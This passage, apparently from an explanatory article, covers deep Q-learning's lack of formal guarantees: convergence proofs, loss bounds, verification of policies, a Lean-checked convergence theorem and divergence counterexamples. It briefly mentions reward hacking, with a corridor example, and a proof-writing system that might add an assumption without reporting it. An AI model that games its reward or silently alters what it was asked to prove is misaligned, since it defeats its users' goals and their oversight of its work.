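# Deep Q-learning and formal guarantees: why the trained network comes with none, and what can be proved instead

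## What deep Q-learning tries to compute, and what a guarantee would be

Deep Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. It builds on Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. In Q-learning, the program estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, corrects the estimates with experience, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Deep Q-learning keeps these estimates in a neural network instead of a table. It became famous in 2015, when Google DeepMind reported a network that played Atari video games about as well as a professional games tester.

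A network that plays a video game badly does no harm, but developers also want to use learned controllers in cars and power systems. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) names the lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour as a major barrier to such uses. A guarantee here means a mathematical proof, as opposed to a good record in trials. Whether anyone can supply one depends a good deal on what the proof has to show.

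### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent (the program that chooses the actions) got there. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with each later one scaled down by a further factor of γ:

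r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three cells, one above the other, with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and either exit ends the episode, so the agent should go down.

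The action value Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following that policy from then on. Q* is the action value under the best policy. With γ = 0.9, moving down from the bottom cell is worth 1, because the reward arrives at once. Moving down is worth 0.9 from the middle cell, where the reward is one step further away, and 0.81 from the top cell, where it is two steps further away. Moving up from the middle cell is worse than moving down, but the agent can still turn round in the top cell, so the move is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

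| Cell | Value of moving up | Value of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | 0.81 | 1 |

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest value in each row. Acting greedily on Q* is optimal in this corridor and in any finite MDP, so an agent with the right table needs no map or planning. The designer chooses γ. At γ = 0, only the final step has any value, so the table doesn't distinguish between actions in the upper two cells. At γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so up and down are worth the same in the middle cell.

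The values in the table hang together in a particular way, which the Bellman optimality equation states:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E is the average over the possible next states. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For moving down from the middle cell, this gives the correct value, 0 + 0.9 × max(0.81, 1) = 0.9.

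Q* is the only function that satisfies the equation for all states and actions at once. If an estimate replaces Q*, the two sides generally differ, and the difference is the Bellman error. An estimate with zero Bellman error everywhere must be Q*, but zero error at a single entry doesn't make that entry correct. For example, a table filled with zeros has zero Bellman error at five of the six entries, yet four of those five are wrong. The only nonzero error is at the bottom cell, where moving down gives a reward of 1 and the table has 0.

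### Learning the values from experience

With the transition probabilities in hand, one can solve the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. Q-learning does without them. After each move the agent has four pieces of data, namely the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, and it changes one entry of its table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

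The arrow means "replace the old value with". The term r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) is the target, a one-step sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The term in square brackets is the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the update removes.

Two features of this rule cause much of the later difficulty. First, the target contains the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. Second, because of the maximum, the rule is meant to learn the value of the best policy whatever the agent does next, so the agent can gather data with a different policy, which is called off-policy learning. A common choice is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise.

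Murphy traces the rule through the corridor, starting from a table of zeros with η = 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it leaves by the bottom exit, and the entry for that last move becomes 1. Nothing else changes, since every other target is zero. In the second episode the entry for moving down from the middle cell becomes 0.9, and in the third the entry above it becomes 0.81. Information about the reward travels back roughly one cell per episode, and after four episodes the whole table equals Q*.

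A table works for six entries but is impractical for video images, so deep Q-learning uses a network instead. The network takes in a state and outputs one estimate per action, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but updating the network also shifts its estimates for other states, including states the agent has never visited. This lets the network generalise, but it also moves the targets that the network is learning to match. The usual proof for the table relies on each application of the Bellman equation shrinking the largest error by a factor of γ, which may no longer hold with a network. Murphy attributes the resulting instability to combining bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation (storing values in a formula or network with shared parameters). Deep Q-networks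 add a replay buffer of past experience and a periodically frozen copy of the network for computing targets, which Murphy describes as a heuristic.

### Guarantees about convergence

One possible guarantee is that training converges to Q*. Q-learning with a table does converge if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate decays suitably. But this result describes the limit of infinite training. Real training stops after finitely many steps, and the convergence theorem alone doesn't bound the table's error at that point.

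Murphy reports a 2024 proof that this kind of bootstrapped value learning converges with a neural network, even off-policy, if the network's design keeps its outputs bounded and its last hidden layer is wide enough. The proof does not cover an ordinary deep Q-network unless it meets those conditions.

### Guarantees about lost reward

A different guarantee concerns the finished policy: it loses at most a stated amount of return against the best one. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a bound of this type. If every estimate lies within ε of the corresponding Q* value (this ε is an error size and has nothing to do with exploration), then the greedy policy loses at most

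2ε / (1 − γ)

from any starting state. The reasoning is short. The agent prefers a worse action only if the estimates rank it at least as high as the best one, and two estimates that are each off by at most ε can hide a true gap of at most 2ε. The agent might make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

The corridor shows how small errors in the estimates can cause a much larger loss. Suppose that in the middle cell the estimate for moving up is 0.09 too high and the one for moving down is 0.09 too low, with everything else correct. The estimates are then 0.819 for up and 0.81 for down, so a greedy agent moves back and forth between the middle and top cells forever. Starting from the middle cell, it loses the entire 0.9 it could have earned, although no estimate is off by more than 0.09. The bound allows a loss of up to 1.8. If every error were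 below 0.085, the agent would rank the actions correctly in all three cells and lose nothing.

So the bound is loose in some cases and close to the actual loss in others, and it grows as γ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the closely related bound for values of states, 2γε/(1 − γ), and calculates that a 1% error in the values can lead to a loss of up to 198%, which corresponds to γ = 0.99.

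A more basic problem is that computing ε requires knowing Q*, which would make training unnecessary. Singh and Yee acknowledge this and offer a substitute based on the Bellman error. If that error is at most δ in every state, the estimates lie within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. Substituting this into the bound for action values gives 2δ/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 times δ at γ = 0.99. But this bound requires the largest Bellman error over all states, and training measures the error only in states the agent visited, which is a severe restriction for a network that takes images as input.

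Singh and Yee also warn that, in a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal, a small loss can still mean total failure if heavy discounting gives success and failure almost the same value. With γ = 0.1, going down from the top of the corridor is worth 0.01. A policy with a certified loss of at most 0.01 could therefore fail to reach the exit every time it starts there.

### Guarantees about behaviour

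The remaining kind of guarantee does not involve reward. Someone specifies a property that the finished policy should have, then proves that the policy has it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines formal verification as proof that an existing program satisfies a formal specification. It distinguishes this from falsification, the search for a counterexample, which is a concrete case that violates the specification. A search that finds no counterexample proves that the program satisfies the specification only if the search was exhaustive.

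Marzari and colleagues divide such properties by how much time they cover. A step-wise property concerns one decision of the network, over a whole set of inputs. Their example is a robot that steers by laser range readings and can go forward, left or right. The input set contains the readings for an obstacle straight ahead, with each reading allowed to vary within some margin for sensor noise. The property is that the network does not choose "forward" for any input in that set. In symbols, with f for the network, X for the set of inputs and Y for the set of unsafe outputs, the property fails if there is some x in X with f(x) in Y. The environment is not part of this statement, so a general-purpose verifier, a program that reasons about all the inputs in a set at once, can try to check the property given only the network and the two sets.

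A multi-step, or closed-loop, property concerns everything that can happen as the policy and its environment act on each other over time. For the same robot, one such property is that no run from a given set of starting states ever reaches a collision. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) gives two common forms for runs of up to n steps. An invariance property requires the state to stay inside a safe set at every step, and a reachability property requires it to enter a goal set at some step. The agent that shuttles between the top two cells of the corridor satisfies the invariance property "never leave by the top exit" and violates the reachability property "leave by the bottom exit within 200 steps". Proving either kind of property requires a model of how the environment responds, and the proof holds for that model and that number of steps.

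Step-wise proofs do not automatically combine into a closed-loop proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, because past a certain point it can no longer stop in time, even though it is still on the road. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraints now from the states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. A step-wise property can help with the cliff, for instance by requiring the car to brake at a certain distance, but choosing that distance requires knowledge of the car. Marzari and colleagues make a similar point about small errors, which can compound over a long run even when each decision is robust on its own.

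### Why a high test score is something else

A high average test score gives none of these guarantees. It does not measure the distance to Q* or bound the loss from every starting state, and it covers only the tested runs.

König and colleagues demonstrate the last point with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. They picked six policies with near-maximal average scores. The policies were decision trees, some of them extracted from a deep Q-network, because trees are easier to analyse. Their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one of them the proof got no further than step 27. A policy may still be safe when the proof fails, since the verifier overestimates the set of states that a policy can reach and sometimes runs out of memory. But for two of the six they found actual runs that went wrong.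 One of these two failed from just 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, 1,000 test episodes have about one chance in 8,000 of hitting a bad start.

Tests without failures are still evidence. If a controller completes a thousand randomly drawn runs without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. This bound holds only for starts drawn the same way as in the test, and a controller that will run millions of times could still fail about 3,000 times per million runs.

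In CartPole, the reward matches the safety requirement because the agent earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. If a policy that never fails exists, knowing Q* exactly would give us one. In other tasks, the reward often leaves out a requirement. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives driving as a typical example, where the reward is for reaching the destination quickly and a separate safety constraint covers accidents. An agent that optimises only the reward has no incentive to satisfy the constraint. Murphy discusses this as reward hacking, where the agent maximises the reward it was given but the result is not what the user wanted.

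The problem arises in the corridor if the middle cell is a doorway that must stay clear and the reward does not reflect this. Q* is then unchanged, and training can converge to it exactly, but the optimal policy from the top cell goes through the doorway. A penalty for entering the cell prevents this only if it exceeds 0.81. With a penalty of 0.5, going down from the top cell is still worth 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, compared with 0 for the top exit, so the optimal policy still goes through the doorway.

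## Q-learning with a table: a convergence proof checked by computer

Q-learning converges to Q* when each pair of state and action has its own entry in a table. The full proof dates from 1992, and a version checked step by step by computer followed in 2025. The method works mainly because of a property of the Bellman equation that takes only a few lines to prove.

### Why the errors shrink

Take any table of estimates Q and work out the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation for every state and action. The results form a new table. This operation is the Bellman optimality operator, written B here:

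(BQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Q* is the table that B leaves unchanged.

Now take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, whose entries differ by at most d. Apply B to both and compare a single entry. The rewards cancel, which leaves

(BQ₁)(s,a) − (BQ₂)(s,a) = γ · E[ max Q₁(s′,a′) − max Q₂(s′,a′) ]

If each number in a list changes by at most d, the largest number also changes by at most d. So the difference inside the brackets is at most d for every possible next state, and so is its average. The two new entries therefore differ by at most γd. Since this holds for every entry, applying B to any two tables shrinks the largest difference between their corresponding entries to at most γ times what it was. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction.

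If Q₂ is Q*, which B doesn't change, the argument shows that the largest error in BQ is at most γ times the largest error in Q. It also shows that there is only one Q*. If B left two tables unchanged, their largest difference d would satisfy d ≤ γd, so d would be 0. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out in its version of the proof that the argument needs only the environment's transition probabilities to be non-negative and sum to 1.

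The smallest example has one state and one action, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from an estimate of 0, each application of B replaces Q with 1 + 0.9Q:

| Applications of B | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 7.29 |

The error falls by exactly 10% with each application and is below 0.1 after 44 applications. In the three-cell corridor, starting from a table of zeros, the largest error goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and then 0, because by then the reward has affected every entry.

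### Estimates built on estimates

Bootstrapping corrects estimates using other estimates, but when γ is below 1 they can't all be too high by the same constant c and still agree with each other. If every estimate is Q* + c, the maximum in the next state is also too high by c, and the equation multiplies it by γ before adding the reward. One application of B therefore turns Q* + c into Q* + γc. In the one-state example, an estimate of 15 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, so the offset drops from 5 to 4.5, then to 4.05, and continues to shrink toward zero. Moves that end the episode have no next estimate, so they lose the offset at once.

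A constant offset would also do little harm while it lasted, because it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Errors that differ between actions are more harmful, but the contraction shrinks them too.

With γ = 1 and no terminal state, this protection disappears. In the one-state example, the estimates grow without limit (1, 2, 3, ...) because the total reward is infinite and no number satisfies Q = 1 + Q. If the reward is 0 instead, the equation becomes Q = Q, which is true for every number, so an estimate that starts at 5 stays at 5.

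Even a terminal state may not be enough if the agent can avoid it. Suppose γ = 1 in the corridor, the two exit moves have their correct values of 0 and 1, and the other four entries are all 5. Each of those four equals its reward of 0 plus the largest estimate in the next cell, which is 5, so the Bellman equation holds everywhere. But the true value of each of those four moves is 1. A greedy agent in the bottom cell would go up, because the estimate is 5 for going up and 1 for leaving, and it would never leave the corridor.

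### The theorem of Watkins and Dayan

Q-learning can't apply B directly, because each update uses only one random next state. The update's target equals the correct entry of BQ on average, but any single target may be far off. The algorithm has to average out this noise while its estimates are still changing.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this works under the following conditions:

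- The sets of states and actions are finite, the environment is a Markov decision process with γ below 1, and the rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates η₁, η₂, η₃, … used at successive visits lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Every entry of the table then converges to its Q* value with probability 1. Runs that don't converge are possible, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but together they have probability zero.

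The learning rates must shrink, but not too fast. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its true value is 1. With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate is the average of its starting value and all the rewards so far, which converges to 1. If the rate stays at 0.1, the squares of the rates have an infinite sum, and the estimate never settles because each new reward keeps moving it by about 0.1. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. Their sum is finite, and the starting value's weight in the estimate never falls below one half.

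The requirement of infinitely many visits is strong, but Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, because the agent may have been unlucky however often it has tried an action. The moves it learns from don't have to be consecutive or in any particular order. They can come from any behaviour that keeps trying every action in every state, so the guarantee is off-policy.

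Their proof turns the learner's history into a card game. Each move has a card that records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card holds the initial table. To take action a in state s, a player searches down the deck for a card that matches both, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below that one. On tails, the player discards the card and continues searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate, and the game ends.

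If the top card matches, the value of the action is

η · (r + γ · best value in the next state with the remaining cards) + (1 − η) · (value of the same action with the remaining cards)

This is the Q-learning update, so after n moves the learner's table contains exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. The rest of the proof shows that as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the game's optimal values approach Q*.

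Modern proofs usually treat Q-learning as a noisy way of applying B. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the contraction guarantees a single table to converge to, and that the shrinking learning rates control the noise.

Watkins and Dayan also extend their result to γ = 1, provided the agent is certain to reach a terminal state whatever it does. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), which gives a new proof of the theorem, Tsitsiklis describes this as an assumption that all policies eventually lead to such a state. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because an agent can move back and forth between two cells forever.

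### Why check the proof again?

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, November 2025) presents what Zhang describes as the first formal verification that Q-learning converges with probability 1. He wrote the proof in Lean 4, a proof assistant. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Zhang's proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's large community library of mathematics.

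Zhang did this work because convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are easy to get wrong. He lists a 2012 paper on off-policy actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate together. According to its authors' erratum, a major result in the peer-reviewed version was entirely wrong. A 2021 paper on average-reward learning pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed article had given only a "pseudoproof" of its main result. The second edition of a standard textbook on stochastic approximation, the theory behind such proofs, fixed a major gap in the first edition. These errors are good reasons not to take the field's proofs on trust, though none of them is in Watkins and Dayan's proof.

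Zhang also objects that papers skip some of the probability theory. "With probability 1" refers to a probability distribution over infinitely long runs, and someone has to construct that distribution and show that the relevant averages exist. He knows of no earlier work in reinforcement learning theory that went through all these details. He expects that they can be filled in for finite problems, but he suspects that some published results for infinite problems need extra assumptions.

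### What Zhang proved

The formal theorem covers the update rule from the previous section, with a learning rate that depends only on the total number of steps t:

ηₜ = 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1

Early work on Q-learning used a separate counter for each state-action pair, so that a pair's learning rate fell only when the agent visited it. Zhang leaves these counters out because practitioners rarely use them and they serve mostly to simplify the proof.

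The agent must follow one fixed policy, and the resulting sequence of state-action pairs must form an irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain. Irreducible means that the agent can get from any pair to any other, and aperiodic means that the possible return times to a pair have no common divisor above 1. In a finite chain, irreducibility ensures that the agent visits every pair infinitely often with probability 1, so Zhang doesn't have to assume this separately.

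These assumptions are narrower than those of 1992. They exclude ordinary ε-greedy exploration, in which the policy changes whenever the greedy action changes. Zhang expects that covering algorithms whose behaviour depends on their own estimates will require major changes to his framework. The assumptions also exclude the corridor as it stands, because an agent that leaves it never returns. The range for ν comes from the proof technique, and a pen-and-paper proof already exists for ν = 1. When the samples are independent of each other, Zhang's Lean proof allows any learning rates that meet the two conditions on their sums.

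The proof tracks a single measure of the table's total error. The largest error would be the natural choice, but it isn't a smooth function of the table. Zhang instead raises the errors to a high power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, which comes close to the largest error when p is large. He then shows that if z is the square of this quantity, its expected value after a step is at most

(1 − T)z + C·T²

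where T is proportional to the learning rate and C is a constant. A theorem by Robbins and Siegmund from 1971 implies that z goes to 0 with probability 1 if the values of T have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one.

The contraction supplies the shrinking term, (1 − T)z, but it is weaker than before. The agent moves an entry towards its target in only a fraction f of all steps, so the factor γ becomes 1 − f(1 − γ). For a state-action pair that comes up 1% of the time, with γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.999. The remaining difficulty is that successive samples depend on each other, since each state follows from the last. Zhang handles this by grouping the steps into blocks and analysing the change over each block.

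He started with no knowledge of Lean and completed the project in three months of part-time work. One formula for a conditional expectation, which a human reader would accept at a glance, took about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the total.

### Earlier work in Coq and Isabelle

Earlier projects had already checked some of this mathematics with proof assistants. CertRL, a 2021 project in the proof assistant Coq, verified value iteration and policy iteration. Value iteration applies B repeatedly, so CertRL covers the contraction argument but not learning from random samples. Vajjha, Trager and colleagues (2022) then used Coq to prove Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result from the 1950s about noisy step-by-step estimation.

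*Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning* (Chevallier, 2024) formalises Markov decision processes, the Q-learning algorithm and Dvoretzky's theorem in a third proof assistant, Isabelle. According to Zhang, Chevallier thought a convergence proof for Q-learning was then very close. Zhang disagrees because, without a visit counter, one must first prove that the learning rates used at each state-action pair's visits sum to infinity. This requires a formal theory of the agent's random path, which the Isabelle work lacked.

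### Formal proofs in 2026

Zhang used language models as tutors, and also to search Mathlib and fill in small lemmas. In November 2025 he judged that they could not have completed the project with little or no human help. He thought they still could not turn a theorem from ordinary language into a precise formal statement or design a framework that others could extend.

That assessment is now out of date. Ten months later, *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) described a system of language-model agents that takes a published algorithm, theorem and proof and writes the formal statement and Lean proof without human help. The system completed 33 developments, totalling 490,693 lines of code, in stochastic optimisation, the neighbouring field that studies how to train models from random samples. None uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The work also exposed 28 errors, gaps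 and mismatches in the published sources, including a textbook corollary that has a counterexample. These findings support Zhang's view of informal proofs.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem, and Zhang notes that this still takes human experts. An automated system could make a hard theorem provable by adding an assumption without reporting it. ProofLoom therefore uses a separate agent to review changes to the statement. In a test on 43 difficult cases, removing that agent raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six.

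Theorems can also lose assumptions when they are retold. Yang's 2026 machine-learning conference paper, *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, showed that a widely cited theorem about actor-critic learning is false as commonly retold, because the retelling drops a boundedness assumption without which learning can diverge. Yang also checked a corrected version in Lean, though two of its theorems rely on results from a companion library. *TorchLean* (2026) puts neural networks, Markov decision processes and Bellman operators into one Lean framework, with a small grid world as an example.

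### Limits of the theorem

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that the greedy policy also becomes optimal in the limit of infinitely many updates. The theorem does not bound the error after a finite number of updates.

The one-state example shows how large the error can be, even without randomness. Each update with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1η. Starting from 0 with rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate after a million updates is about 7.4, while the true value is 10. It takes roughly 15 billion updates to get within 1. With Zhang's rates and ν = 0.8, a million updates reduce the error to about 0.006. Both schedules satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions, so the theorem gives the same guarantee for both.

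Zhang's Lean theorems cover only convergence in the limit, though he expects his framework to extend to rates of convergence. Bounds on the error after a finite number of updates require separate proofs, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives such bounds for Q-learning.

The theorem also requires an independent table entry for each state and action. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and no agent will visit every one. Deep Q-learning avoids having to visit them all by sharing parameters between states, but this sharing can destroy the contraction. Watkins and Dayan's proof assumes a look-up table, and they note that Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

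## A two-state problem in which the estimates grow without limit

When states share parameters, Q-learning can fail on a problem with only two states and no randomness. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published the example in 1996. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. There is only one action, so the maximum in the Q-learning target is over a single value. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both states is 0.

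The learner has a single parameter θ instead of a table. Its estimate is θ for the first state and 2θ for the second. This is a small case of linear function approximation, in which each state has fixed numbers called features and the estimate is a weighted sum of them. Here each state has one feature, 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, and θ is the only weight. Setting θ = 0 gives the correct value for both states.

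### One transition, repeated

In the linear case, an update changes the weight in proportion to the feature:

θ ← θ + η · (target − estimate) · feature

For the move from the first state to the second, the target is γ · 2θ, the estimate is θ and the feature is 1. The update therefore multiplies θ by

1 + η(2γ − 1)

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.098. If θ starts at 1, the target is 1.98, and the update raises θ to 1.098. The update also raises the estimate for the second state, which moves the target up to 2.17. The gap between target and estimate therefore grows from 0.98 to 1.08. If the learner keeps updating on this one transition, θ reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

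A smaller learning rate only delays this, because the factor is above 1 for every positive η when γ is above 1/2. With η = 0.001, θ takes about 9,500 updates to reach the same size.

### What happens to the contraction

The Bellman optimality operator B still shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. With θ = 1 the estimates are 1 and 2, and B turns both into 1.98, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.98. But no value of θ gives 1.98 for both states. The closest fit, by least squares with equal weight on the two states, is θ = 1.188, which gives estimates of 1.188 and 2.376. The largest error is then 2.376, which is more than the original 2.

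This fitting step is a projection. Applying B and then projecting multiplies θ by 6γ/5, which is above 1 when γ > 5/6. Q-learning with linear function approximation is meant to find estimates that applying B and then projecting leaves unchanged. Such estimates solve the projected Bellman equation. Here θ = 0 is a solution, but when γ > 5/6, repeating the two steps moves any other starting value further from 0.

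Ordinary Q-learning has the same threshold if it updates both states equally often with a small learning rate. An update on the second state has target 2γθ, estimate 2θ and feature 2, so it changes θ by −4η(1 − γ)θ. Adding the change from the first state gives

η(2γ − 1)θ − 4η(1 − γ)θ = η(6γ − 5)θ

So θ grows at γ = 0.9 and shrinks at γ = 0.8. Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2023) ran this version with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01 in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*, and θ diverged.

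### Data from the process itself

An agent that follows the process leaves the first state once and then stays in the second. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, each update in the second state multiplies θ by 0.996. Starting from 1, θ rises to 1.098 on the first update and then falls to about 0.02 over the next 1,000. It takes 24 updates in the second state to cancel one in the first, so θ would still grow if the agent were returned to the first state after every ten steps.

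The general reason fits in a few lines. Let x be the feature of the current state and y the feature of the next one. With zero rewards, the average change in θ per update is

ηθ · (γ E[xy] − E[x²])

Since (x − y)² can't be negative, xy is at most (x² + y²)/2. In a long run of the process, the next state at one step is the current state at the following step, so x² and y² have the same average. E[xy] is therefore at most E[x²], so the bracket is at most −(1 − γ)E[x²] and θ shrinks on average. Updating both states equally often makes the averages of x² and y² differ, because x is 1 or 2 with equal frequency while y is always 2. E[xy] is then 3, while E[x²] is 2.5.

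### The deadly triad

The example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, because estimates can diverge when all three are present. Here, removing any one of them stops the growth. The table starts from estimates of 1 and 2, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99:

| Learner | Estimate for the first state after 100 updates |
|---|---|
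| All three, updating only on the first transition | about 11,500 |
| A separate table entry for each state | 1.98 |
| Complete returns as targets, without bootstrapping | 0.00003 |
| Data from following the process | 0.74 |

The table learner's estimate stops at 1.98 because the learner never updates the second state's entry, which stays at 2. The estimate is wrong but finite, and it would go to 0 if the learner also visited the second state.

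Removing any of the three limits the method. Without function approximation, it can't handle images. Without bootstrapping, it can't update until the end of a run, and the returns it collects reflect the policy that gathered the data, including its random moves. Without off-policy learning, it can't reuse old data or learn about the best policy while it explores. Deep Q-learning keeps all three, so it can diverge, and how often it does so in practice has to be measured in experiments like those on Atari games.

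Another option is to weaken the bootstrapping without removing it. Carvalho and colleagues do this by applying B several times before each projection. In the two-state example, n applications followed by a least-squares fit multiply θ by 6γⁿ/5, which is below 1 for large enough n. They prove that a large enough n gives convergence in general, if the samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution that covers every state and action. In their experiments, n = 4 was enough for the two-state problem at γ = 0.9. But at γ = 0.99, n must be at least 19 by the formula, and the method has to try every sequence of n actions in a simulator, which with two actions means about 500,000 sequences for each update.

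### Baird's counterexample

The two-state problem has only one action, so it leaves out the choice of policy, which Baird's 1995 counterexample includes. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) describes a version with seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of states 1 to 6 at random. All rewards in Baird's original are zero. The agent takes the first action with probability 1/7, whatever its estimates are, so it visits all seven states equally often.

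For the action that leads to state 7, the estimate is θ₁₄ + 2θₓ in each state x from 1 to 6, and 2θ₁₄ + θ₇ in state 7. The shared weight θ₁₄ therefore has coefficient 1 in the first six states and 2 in the state they lead to, much as θ does in the two-state problem. The weights diverge when γ is large enough.

The 14 weights can exactly represent any table of values for the 14 pairs of state and action, so a shortage of parameters doesn't cause the growth. A learner that applied B and refitted all the weights each time would do the same calculation as with a table, and it would converge. Q-learning instead makes small changes for one pair at a time, and a change to θ₁₄ also moves the estimates for other pairs.

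Meyn ran Q-learning on this problem with a reward of 10 in state 7 and ε-greedy exploration. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99 they became stable once ε was small enough. This fits the inequality above, because an agent that rarely acts at random gathers most of its data from the greedy policy, whose value it is estimating.

### Exploration that keeps the weights bounded

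Meyn went on to prove that a certain kind of exploration prevents divergence, a question that had been open for about three decades. The result also appears in a 2024 journal article by Meyn, *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*. A year later, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, added a rate at which the weights approach the bounded set. Neither proof changes the Q-learning update, but both restrict the setting:

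- The states and actions are finite, and the estimates are linear in fixed features. Meyn's theorem also requires that no feature is redundant.
- With probability ε the agent acts at random. Otherwise it uses a softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(κ × its estimated value).
- Once the weight vector is longer than 1, κ is a constant κ₀ divided by that length. κ₀ must be large and ε small.
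- An agent acting purely at random would settle into a single long-run pattern of visits. Liu and colleagues require that it can get from any state to any other, without a fixed cycle.
- The learning rate decays at a suitable speed. In Liu and colleagues' theorem it falls like 1/t, or more slowly but faster than 1/√t.

Because κ₀ is divided by the length of the weight vector, doubling large weights does not change the agent's behaviour. The rule also avoids the sudden switches of an ε-greedy policy, which would invalidate Liu and colleagues' proof.

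For a large κ₀ and a small ε, the agent is almost greedy, so the theorems get their stability by coming close to on-policy learning. Meyn's limit on ε shows how close:

ε < (1 − γ)² / ((1 − γ)² + γ²)

At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 1.2%. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.01%, or one random action in 9,800.

Liu and colleagues also tested their result on what they call Baird's counterexample, with γ = 0.99, and the weights stayed bounded. This is weak evidence, so the case for boundedness rests on the proofs. In their variant every action leads to state 7, so a run stays there unless it is restarted, and staying put was the harmless case in the two-state problem. They also used ε = 0.1, nearly a thousand times Meyn's limit, and a constant learning rate, which their theorem doesn't cover.

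The same paper proves that Q-learning with a table converges to Q* under softmax exploration based on the current estimates, a type of exploration that Zhang's Lean theorem does not cover. For linear function approximation, the paper proves only that the average squared length of the weight vector falls to or below a constant.

### Bounded estimates can still be wrong

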